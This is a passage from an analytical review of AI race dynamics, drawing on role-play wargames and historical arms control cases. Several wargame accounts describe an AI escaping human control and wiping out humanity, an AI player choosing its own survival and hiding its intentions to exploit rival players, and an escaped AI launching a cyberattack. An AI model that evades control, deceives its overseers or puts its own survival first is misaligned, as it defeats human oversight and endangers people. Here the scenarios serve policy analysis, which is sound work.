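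*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that followed. Usually, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. A team writes up to two policy actions and divides its AI research among several projects. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen. They can keep a policy or research project secret, in which case the facilitator resolves it privately.

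Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances unlock which others. One lane covers language and knowledge of the world, and another covers systems that learn by acting in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams also have a budget and scores for soft, military and cyber power, which help decide whether their actions succeed. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and all the teams can lose together.

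When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system had a 70 per cent chance of being safe, for example, the chance of a good ending would be 49 per cent with two teams and 34 per cent with three. Extra developers therefore add risk, as they do in the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model of computing prices.

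### Forty-three games

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in all. Most had 8 to 12 players. The groups included AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student societies.

The facilitators had also helped to design the game, and they are among the paper's authors. They were supposed to write up each game on a form, but only 17 games have one. A fourth researcher, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each facilitator then listed lessons separately, and the three of them sorted the lists into groups. Most of their results are therefore impressions of how often something happened:

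| Event | How often, according to the facilitators |
|---|---|
| Companies race each other when all research is public | Almost always |
| States race through companies that they fund or support | Most games |
| States race each other directly | A large minority of games |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for computing power | About a third of the most recent games |
| The bloc that is behind attacks the leader | "Quite a few games" |
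| States agree to slow down or develop the technology jointly | A few games, usually with at least one defection |
| A team uses nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delays deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

In these games, governments usually reacted to problems after they appeared. While companies were pursuing radically transformative AI, some government players were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons. The public was also slow to react. AI became the deciding issue in an American presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end.

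In some games, governments took strong safety measures in the first turns and then moved on to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that real governments could become complacent in the same way and might return to safety only after a serious accident. Avin and colleagues had previously found that cooperation was easier when it began early and the players kept expanding it, so a single early agreement may achieve little by itself.

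Players often tried to negotiate when a race was nearly over. These talks usually failed, and hurried agreements often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes. Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification, though the ending still typically depended on a dice roll.

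### Results that the rules helped to produce

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments regulate or plan in advance. The finding that companies outrun governments is therefore partly an assumption. It also depends on the players, since most government teams failed to prevent companies from racing ahead, even after it had happened several times in one game. But the rules limited each team to two policy actions every two years, so a government that used one on AI safety had only one left for everything else. This limit may also explain why attention to safety faded.

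The contrast between the United States and China has a similar problem. Every two turns, a dice roll decides an American election, and the facilitators describe no matching rule for China's leadership. An American team that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass an extra check for opposition in Congress or the courts. The facilitators found that changes of government disrupted American policy, while China was more consistent and could nationalise companies more easily. These rules are reasonable, but a game that contains them can't provide independent evidence for those findings.

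Knowing when the game will end may also make players more reckless. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Gruetzemacher and his colleagues say a game lasts four to five hours, so players know roughly when it will stop. A known last round removes the threat of later punishment, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When states have agreed to slow down, the facilitator may ask each one in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. This question may prompt some players to consider cheating when they otherwise wouldn't.

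No player represents the public, so the facilitator's account of events and the dice largely determine how quickly citizens respond. The designers tried adding other teams in the early free-form games, but teams that could neither develop nor regulate advanced AI had few options and rarely changed the outcome. That is a good reason to leave them out of an afternoon's game, but leaving them out means the game provides little evidence about voters.

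A built-in assumption can still be correct. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected, partly to surprise players, and later found that the faster pace was closer to reality. An exercise can explore what would follow from fast progress, but its results don't show that progress will be fast.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. He also warned them that a catastrophe was certain unless somebody invested in safety. They kept racing, and in the game's 2027 one team deployed a model it wasn't sure was safe. The model escaped human control and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology. The players chose to race and to deploy, but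 the moderator supplied the link between blocking chip exports and an invasion.

### Memory and selection

The only exact number in the table is the count of delays, which was zero. In almost all games, facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team a chance to wait. If 40 independent games had included that offer and no team had waited, a true rate of delay above about 7 per cent would be unlikely. That estimate would apply only to similar groups playing the same game, and the games were not fully independent because the facilitators regularly exchanged lessons.

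The other entries depend more on memory. A facilitator is more likely to remember a war in the last ten minutes of a game than a quiet game from three years earlier, and 26 of the games have no form to check those memories against. An outside observer could replace these impressions with counts by recording each game using definitions fixed in advance.

Participants were recruited mainly by word of mouth. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways to do good and has many members who work on AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. These players probably worried more about AI than the average minister does, which makes their refusal to delay more striking. But they may have been acting as they imagined a reckless executive would.

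Most players came from Europe and the United States, and none of the in-person games took place in China. The facilitators noticed that players were more comfortable in Western roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The finding that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States therefore mainly reflects how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders.

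### Advisers in a crisis

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials from several departments began meeting in the White House Situation Room in 2022 to plan for AGI. Their exercises pitted possible American actions against possible Chinese ones, but the details are classified.

RAND publishes more about its own exercises, called Day After AGI. In each two-hour session, 10 to 16 people face a crisis in two stages. They often play the president's senior security advisers, while the facilitator plays the national security adviser. Girven, who helps run the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now gives a total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest published set, ten exercises in which a total of 119 participants dealt with a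 pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in an earlier *Infinite Potential* report, describe six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. Participants first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help. Participants who thought that being first would bring a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who stressed the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

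These recommendations fit Abraham and colleagues' model of two countries. The first group believed in a large first-mover advantage, *A* − *B*, and the second in a large shared danger, *c*. The exercise supports the idea that such beliefs matter to policy advisers, but it can't show that the beliefs caused the advice. A participant who already favoured confrontation might have adopted whichever belief justified it. To test whether beliefs change the advice, RAND could give randomly chosen groups different intelligence reports about the size of the advantage or the danger.

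Participants on the same committee also disagreed with one another, whereas the model gives each government one set of payoffs. They had to judge whether the company was telling the truth, a problem that most of the models in earlier sections leave out by assuming that a government knows when AGI has arrived.

A second *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario that begins with a huge cyberattack. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The 50 participants included 17 current or former American officials, and most of the others were analysts.

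The players were unsure who had attacked as well as what a rival's aims were, and their advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a coalition that included China. If the attacker was an AI that had escaped control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could destroy the cooperation it needed.

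Notetakers recorded these discussions as they happened, so Smith and colleagues can report that attribution came up in all four runs and the public's reaction in two. This avoids much of the memory problem in *Intelligence Rising*, but the exercise leaves out strategic interaction. Nobody plays China, and the second stage is scripted, so participants never see a rival respond to their advice. The attacker also always turns out to be an AI, so the exercise can't show how likely such an attack is. It can help a government find gaps in its plans, which is RAND's stated purpose.

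### An AI at the table

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *Plan A*, runs an exercise based on *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players, whose roles included an American president, a chief of staff and a single representative of the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved at the scenario's pace.

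Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined that it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. In *Intelligence Rising*, a dice roll decides whether a finished system is safe, but in this exercise Adler could plan, hide his intentions and exploit disagreements between the other players. None of the models in earlier sections includes the AI as a player.

Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be, so the exercise could understate the danger. It could also overstate the danger, because a person playing a selfish AI will look for chances to betray the others.

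Other sessions suggest that starting conditions matter a lot. The humans won easily when a cautious and capable American government led an international pause, but the AIs won easily in a session where the cautious government was China's. China had less computing power and influence, so it had little to offer the United States in return for a pause, and it couldn't persuade even partners such as Brazil to support its proposal. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence. Each version was played only once, so the difference could also be due to the players, and one experienced participant thought China could have bargained more aggressively.

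*AGI × Animals Wargame* reports on an adaptation that gave groups outside government a larger role. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played governments, companies, campaigners, funders and the media at a meeting in Warsaw. Great-power moves and food shortages repeatedly overrode the campaigns, and mass mobilisation struggled against political crackdowns. The result suggests that public pressure may weaken in a security crisis, but the organisers had written geopolitical stress into the starting scenario. The game also tested campaigns for animals, and a campaign about AI itself might do better.

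### Moves that the models left out

Supporters of role-play value the reasons behind players' decisions as well as the decisions. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the discussion after a game is essential because players can explain how they made their choices under stress. Their explanations can show that two players made the same move out of different fears.

A game can also change what officials believe. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped move American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. But a vivid game can persuade people even if its assumptions are wrong. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense" of how quickly things could go wrong, so he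 is partly trying to persuade them.

Role-play is most useful to modellers when it produces moves they had not considered. *Intelligence Rising* includes both states and companies in one game, unlike any of the models of competing developers. Its players made deals between the two, including one in which an American company agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for government resources. Companies also signed safety agreements and secretly continued the forbidden research.

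The facilitators also came to think that an agreement protecting every state's autonomy was critical, because a state that expected the winner to dominate it might start a war to prevent deployment. A model could represent such an agreement as a higher payoff for coming second, although the loser would still need a reason to believe that the winner would honour it.

Theft was another common late move. One bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and the second could steal the first's work just before deployment. Suppose that in Abraham and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma (*A* at 10, *B* at 2, *x* at 0.25 and *c* at 1) the loser steals the system with probability *t*, and that each country gets 6 if the theft happens. The expected difference between winning and losing falls from 8 to 8 × (1 − *t*), and the gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting *c*, falls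 from 2 to 2 × (1 − *t*). If *t* is above one-half, that gain is less than *c* and the game becomes a coordination game. Weak security would then reduce the temptation to race, but it could also make the outcome more dangerous, because two teams would have a system to deploy instead of one.

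## Historical cases of technology control

Governments have had to decide what to do about atomic bombs, biological weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals, and some of them left records of their reasoning. Researchers can use these records to test strategic models on decisions that, unlike those in role-play exercises, had real consequences.

### How to test a model on the past

Suppose a model predicts that two governments will agree to limit a weapon if and only if each can check on the other. A researcher should first state that prediction, then use documents from the time to find out how well each government thought it could check on the other, and only then look at the outcome. This order keeps the researcher from choosing payoffs to fit the outcome.

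Researchers can't identify the game from the outcome alone, because several games end in the same way. Two governments race if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in a coordination game without enough trust. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what each government would have done if it had been certain that the other would hold back. A secret memo from before the decision is good evidence of this. A memoir is weaker evidence because its author knows the outcome, and a public speech is weaker still because its purpose is to influence people.

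The choice of cases can also mislead. A researcher who studies only failed negotiations may find distrust in all of them and blame it for the failures, even if there was just as much distrust in the successful ones. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) guards against this by comparing the Soviet–American nuclear race, in which the rivals often negotiated limits, with a nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France, in which the rivals never tried to. But any two cases differ in many ways, so a single comparison can suggest an explanation more easily than it can rule one out.

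### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if the world accepted international control of atomic energy. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this offer for lessons about later technologies, including AI.

The most detailed proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant, and spread the plants across several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the system broke down. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added swift punishment for violators and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to destroy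 all atomic bombs within three months and keep the veto. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

In Abraham and colleagues' two-country model, four numbers determine what kind of game this was. The historical record contains some evidence about each number but no usable value for any.

| Quantity | What the record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, the value of being first | Many American officials expected the bomb to win them concessions, but Secretary of State Byrnes found that it didn't help in talks with Moscow | A scale on which to compare diplomatic leverage with security |
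| *B*, the value of being second | Stalin thought he could catch up, or make up for the bomb with larger conventional forces | How much safer he expected a Soviet bomb to make him |
| *x*, the chance that a country which holds back still comes first | In 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, thought others could catch up in four years; General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project, expected a much longer monopoly | A meaning for "first" when one side has already finished |
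| *c*, the harm that a race does to both | Many people expected a future war to wipe out cities, and Groves spoke of "only" 40 million American casualties | The probability that officials attached to such a war |

The disagreement about *x* allows a rough test of the model. In the model, a country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*. Suppose *A* − *B* is 8 and *c* is 1. An official who thinks a rival could hardly catch up might put *x* at 0.45, in which case accelerating loses 0.6. One who expects a rival to catch up quickly might put *x* at 0.1, in which case accelerating gains 2.2. The model implies that officials who were confident of the American lead should have been more willing to hold back.

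Groves, who was the most confident that the American atomic monopoly would last, opposed international control, while Bush and Conant, who expected a short monopoly, wanted it. In the model, two countries start level and compete for something neither has, but in 1946 the United States already had the bomb. The longer an official expected the monopoly to last, the more there was to lose by giving it up. The model may suit two countries that are equally close to AGI, but it would mislead anyone who applied it to a country that already had AGI.

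The order of events caused another difficulty that a single table leaves out. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the completed plan is worth 6 to each side, and that failure to agree is worth 5 to the United States and 3 to the Soviet Union. If the Americans quit after the survey, they get 7 and the Soviets get 1. The Americans would therefore quit at that point, so the Soviets refuse to start, although both sides would prefer the completed plan to no agreement. The Soviet plan had the same problem in reverse, because the Americans would have disarmed before they could be sure of anything in return.

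This explanation assumes that both governments wanted the completed plan, which is doubtful. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail, and that clearer policymaking would not have saved them. Historians think Stalin would have built a bomb in any case. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said so forty years later, but he was speaking from memory, and Soviet records are much less complete than American ones.

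The assumption that a state acts as a single player fails badly here. Baruch changed the plan partly out of vanity, since he refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He then fought hardest over the veto, which critics at the time considered irrelevant because no Security Council vote could stop other countries from acting once the system had collapsed. An analyst who coded payoffs from Baruch's speeches would have given the veto too much weight.

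Officials also did not know their own side's payoffs. Groves kept the number of bombs so secret that a war plan of January 1946 called for 196, although the United States had about seven at the end of that year. American officials knew even less about the Soviet programme, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of them.

The public influenced the talks from the beginning. Domestic pressure led President Truman to commit the country to the principle of international control before Byrnes had asked Moscow for anything in return. But public opinion didn't clearly favor one policy. In polls taken in September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought the country couldn't keep it for long.

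The years of American nuclear monopoly also bear on the claim that states will attack a rival's project before it succeeds. Several generals and commentators called for a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten one. The United States never launched one. The public was tired of war, the air force didn't know where to aim, and many officials thought the Soviet bomb was years away. Critics of deterrence by sabotage expect poor intelligence to be a problem for AI too.

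The episode shows that a leading power can seriously discuss giving up a decisive technology soon after acquiring it. But the Acheson–Lilienthal Report relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that nobody could readily use it in a bomb, and this turned out to be impractical. An AI agreement that depends on an unproven monitoring device would carry a similar risk.

Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences. Some make control harder, because companies develop most AI, its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city, and its military value has no obvious limit. Others could make it easier, since they judge that today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and Stalin's Soviet Union did. They also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed its outcome, so the reasoning of the people involved is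 better evidence than the result.

### Which game were the superpowers playing?

After 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads, and the prisoner's dilemma became the usual model of their race. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compared it with other possibilities by coding each side's preferences separately. An arms race requires only that each side prefer racing to holding back alone, which is true in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock and in a coordination game. They excluded chicken because it is too unstable to describe rivals who keep arming year after year.

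The two sides may also have different preferences, so one side's preferences can fit a prisoner's dilemma while the other's fit deadlock. Downs and colleagues asked how well unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation would work under different preferences and kinds of uncertainty. Their examples came from arms races that did not end in war, so their conclusions may not hold for races that did.

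By May 1955, Soviet and American negotiators were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, found from declassified documents that the American government did not want an agreement at the time. The game was therefore deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lack of trust could explain the failure, and better verification would not have helped. He also found that political coalitions inside each country pushed for arms. A model with one player per state can't represent these coalitions.

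Evangelista's sources show how long such a test can take. They included a June 1955 memo from the Secretary of Defense to President Eisenhower. Officials refused to release much of it in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989. For those 34 years, anyone who inferred American preferences from the government's public proposals would have identified the wrong game.

The psychologist Scott Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, combined a survey of United States senators' preferences with answers from people standing in for Soviet leaders and a review of official statements. He concluded that the superpowers might be in what he called a perceptual dilemma, in which each side likes mutual disarmament best and fears disarming alone most, but believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed.

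A government with such a belief will race even though it prefers mutual restraint (see the opening section). Each side then takes the other's weapons as proof that its own belief was right.

A gesture of restraint can correct a mistaken belief, but it can't change a real preference for racing. In a laboratory experiment, Plous (1987) found that opening with unconditional cooperation worked better in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) recommended a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit. For that paper, he also asked members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments to estimate what the superpowers' leaders wanted.

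None of these surveys included Soviet leaders, and an American senator had little reason to admit wanting a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Plous accepted in 1993 that both sides' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. His findings are therefore compatible with Evangelista's, since a government can change its aims over forty years.

Public alarm about radioactive fallout helped push governments towards the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. A payoff table can include that pressure as a loss from continued testing, but the size of the loss changed as people learned about fallout.

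Plous's work is a useful warning for Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Even if they are right about American and Chinese interests, the two governments could still race if each misreads the other. Researchers could look for such misreadings now by surveying officials in Washington and Beijing, rather than waiting decades for the archives to open. But AI, unlike nuclear warheads, also brings profits and growth, so a government might want to race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

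### Transparent enough and still secure

Governments that want to limit arms still have to check on each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspectors may see more than a treaty requires. States could save enormous sums by agreeing not to arm, and inspections could in principle expose any cheating, but the same inspections can show a rival where and how to attack.

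In their model, one state may arm and the other may respond with war or weapons of its own. The two could instead agree that the first will stay unarmed in return for better terms in their disputes. In each period, secret investment in arms produces a weapon with probability λ. If it doesn't, the other state detects the investment with probability τ. The state that could arm keeps to the deal if

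δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ δ × λ × (*W* − *V*) − *k*.

Here δ is the weight on the next period, *S* is what the two states save by avoiding conflict, and *k* is the cost of investing. *W* is what the first state gets once it has the weapon, and *V* is what it gets if caught. The left-hand side is the reward the first state risks losing, and the right-hand side is its temptation to cheat.

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 10. Without a deal, the threatened state gets 5, the state that could arm gets 3, and conflict destroys the remaining 2. If *W* is 8, *V* is 3, *S* is 2, *k* is 0.1, λ is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, the temptation is 0.8, and the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 31 per cent. If spies and satellites alone can provide that chance, the states can make a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal.

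If spies and satellites would detect cheating only 10 per cent of the time, the states need an open deal with inspections. But inspections may also reveal secrets that would help the threatened state in a conflict. In this example, a shift of more than 1.11 points in its favour would make that state better off using what it has learned than keeping to the deal.

| Shift for every extra 10 percentage points of detection | Detection needed | Most detection that is safe | Deal possible? |
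|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 points | 37% | 66% | Yes |
| 0.5 points | 65% | 32% | No |

Inspections must also be better at detecting cheating when they reveal more of military value. A state exposed in this way has to accept worse terms, so it has less to lose by cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that when inspections reveal nothing of military value, some level of monitoring always makes a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

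They tested the theory on three periods, using evidence of what officials thought at the time about monitoring and its dangers.

| Negotiation | Enough monitoring without inspections? | Danger from inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | Avoided | Treaties without inspections |
| Air and land forces, same period | No | Severe | No treaty |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | Severe | No deal, then war |
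| Freeze on strategic weapons, 1964 | No | Severe | No treaty |
| Strategic weapons (SALT I), completed in 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Avoided | Treaty without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Severe | No treaty |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Mild | Treaty with inspections |

The details of individual cases are often more convincing than the table. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would reveal how low its stocks had fallen. Ministers feared that France would then realise that Britain couldn't honour its promise of protection against Germany. In Iraq, the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors could not examine it thoroughly without learning how to reach him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.

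The two rounds of missile talks make the best comparison, because the countries and the weapons were the same. In the first round, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. For the second, they designed a sensor for the gate of a single factory, to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

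But the Soviet leadership also changed between the two rounds, and its new members concluded that the army's secrecy mostly protected waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman treat this as the leadership revising its estimate of how dangerous inspections would be, though leaders who already wanted a treaty had a motive to reach that conclusion. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that domestic upheaval such as a change of leader can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network. This gives domestic politics a larger role than it had in the 2019 model, which treats each state as a single player.

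The Iraqi case supports the trade-off but contradicts another of the model's assumptions, that both sides know all the payoffs. American officials didn't understand how dangerous inspections were for Saddam, and took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The model predicts the failure to reach a deal, but it leaves out this misreading, which helped turn the failure into a war.

Coe and Vaynman point out that these arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause that spending. They chose the cases for variety, not at random from all negotiations, so nobody can calculate from them how often the theory is right.

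Applied to AI, the theory raises the concern that an inspector in a data centre might also see military projects, customers' data and the models themselves. A thief could take a working model by copying it, but couldn't get a missile just by looking inside a missile factory. The equivalent of the factory sensor would be a device that reports only whether chips are being used for forbidden training.

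The theory also gives some reason for optimism, because inspections are less dangerous at civilian sites with few military secrets. That advantage would shrink if armed forces moved into the same buildings. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply each technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. AI looks hard to control on both counts, since the same chips can serve a bank or an army, and a growing share of the economy and the armed forces depends on them.

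### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It provides for no routine inspections. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that developed weapons under cover of civilian work on medicines and vaccines. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

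An agreement deters cheating only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain, *g* (see the section on verification). The Soviet Union faced no inspections and had a veto in the Security Council, so both the chance of detection and the likely penalty were low. Oye (1985) stressed in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that cooperation depends on being able to tell whether others are cooperating. That is especially hard in biology because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

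American restraint needs a different explanation. President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for a treaty. His government saw little use for them alongside its nuclear weapons, and did not want to encourage poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative. For the United States, *g* was zero or negative, and restraint was the better choice whatever the Soviet Union did.

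This also weakened the threat behind the treaty. A government that does better without a weapon can't credibly threaten to build it in response to cheating. The American government publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, but it stayed in the treaty and did not restart its own programme. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington generally avoids acting on violations in order to protect the arms control process. In this case, though, staying in the treaty also served America's interest. War on the Rocks argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

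The Biological Weapons Convention appears to contradict Coe and Vaynman's theory, which predicts no agreement when monitoring is poor and the temptation to cheat is high. But they define a deal as an outcome in which nobody arms, so the convention was not a deal in their sense, because the Soviet Union had a weapons programme. The convention is therefore consistent with their prediction, but the theory doesn't explain why both countries signed it. Perhaps signing required little of either country, since the United States had already disarmed and the Soviet Union didn't intend to.

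The assumption that each side can observe the other's actions failed most clearly, but neither side knew the other's payoffs either. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was still running a secret programme. If the Soviet leadership believed it too, this was partly a perceptual dilemma, although the belief may just have been a convenient excuse. Treating the Soviet Union as one player also ignores how few officials outside the programme knew its extent. Many of the diplomats who defended the treaty probably didn't know. The Soviet public really was a bystander, and even the families in Sverdlovsk didn't know what had killed their relatives.

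The case is a close analogy for any AI agreement that relies on promises about how people will use ordinary equipment. A legitimate company could hide a forbidden project, as Biopreparat did. But training the most powerful AI systems takes large data centres and specialised chips, which are easier to find than a fermenter. Running a finished model takes much less hardware, so limits on training would be easier to check than limits on use. The temptation to cheat would also be greater than it was with biological weapons, because advanced AI can make money in a way that those weapons could not.

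### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of success. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and later amendments phased them out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The economist Scott Barrett, who began in the early 1990s to model why countries join environmental treaties, used the protocol to study how a treaty can attract members when each country would rather let others do the work.

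A simple version of his model has 100 identical countries. A country can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 3 to every country, including the one that makes it. No country acts alone, because it would pay 10 to gain 3. If all countries acted, each would gain a net 300 − 10 = 290.

Members of a treaty do what is best for the members as a group. Three members would not cut, because each cut costs 10 and brings the group only 9. Four members would cut, because each cut brings the group 12, and every member then gains 12 − 10 = 2. None of the four wants to leave, because if one did, the other three would stop cutting and it would get nothing. But a fifth country gets 12 by staying out and only 5 by joining. The stable treaty therefore has four members, although universal membership would be worth 290 to each country.

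Barrett concluded that treaties of this kind attract many members only when they achieve little. If each cut were worth only 0.11 to each country, the stable treaty would have 91 members, but each member would gain 0.01.

The protocol avoided this result by changing the payoffs. It restricted trade in CFCs and related products with countries outside the treaty. Suppose trade between any two countries is worth 0.5 to each, and members and non-members lose their trade with each other. A country then does better by joining if at least 57 of the other 99 have joined; otherwise it does better by staying out. This makes it a coordination game with a tipping point. The protocol also took effect only once at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so early signatories did not have to act alone. A fund created in 1990 paid the extra costs of poorer countries,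 and China and India joined soon afterwards.

The payoffs from the Montreal Protocol were unusually well known. Around the time of the agreement, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that compliance would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency estimated that acting alone would cost the same and bring $1,373 billion in benefits. Acting alone would have been worthwhile even if its benefits were a fiftieth as large.

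There is doubt about how much the Montreal Protocol itself achieved. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that early cuts in CFC emissions resembled what countries would have done voluntarily. Barrett's explanation, that countries joined to avoid trade restrictions and receive payments, is more persuasive for those that joined later, which had less to gain from a healthy ozone layer and more to lose by staying out. The effects of the restrictions, the fund that made the payments and the arrival of cheap substitutes are hard to separate because they came within a few years of each other.

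Treating each country as one player worked reasonably well, though it leaves out the role of companies. The American manufacturer DuPont dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, before the treaty, while European producers still resisted strict ones. Consumers also acted before governments. When scientists first warned about the ozone layer in the 1970s, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, which made later limits cheaper.

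CFC emissions were easier to monitor than any of the weapons, because anyone can measure the air without entering another country's factories. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later took further measurements and traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. Countries could be monitored this way without revealing military secrets, so they did not have to give up security for transparency.

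Governments could copy parts of this design for AI. Members of an agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members, delay the agreement's limits until enough of the leading countries had joined, and share the benefits of AI with countries that held back their own AI development. Trade restrictions would matter more for AI than they did for CFCs if members controlled most of the world's chip supply.

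AI differs from CFCs in how much damage a single violator can do. A country that kept making CFCs did a little extra damage, and the ozone layer could still recover, but a country that built an uncontrollable AI could undo everyone else's restraint. If 20 countries were able to build such a system, and each independently had a 98 per cent chance of keeping its promise not to, the chance that all of them would keep it is only 67 per cent. Being first to make CFCs also brought no special advantage, and manufacturers could sell substitutes instead, whereas a company told not to build superintelligence may have nothing comparable to sell.

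## How well strategic models have forecast policy decisions

Game theorists have rarely tested how well they can forecast real decisions. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong compared their field to a drug industry that had never run a trial.

### Game theorists against students

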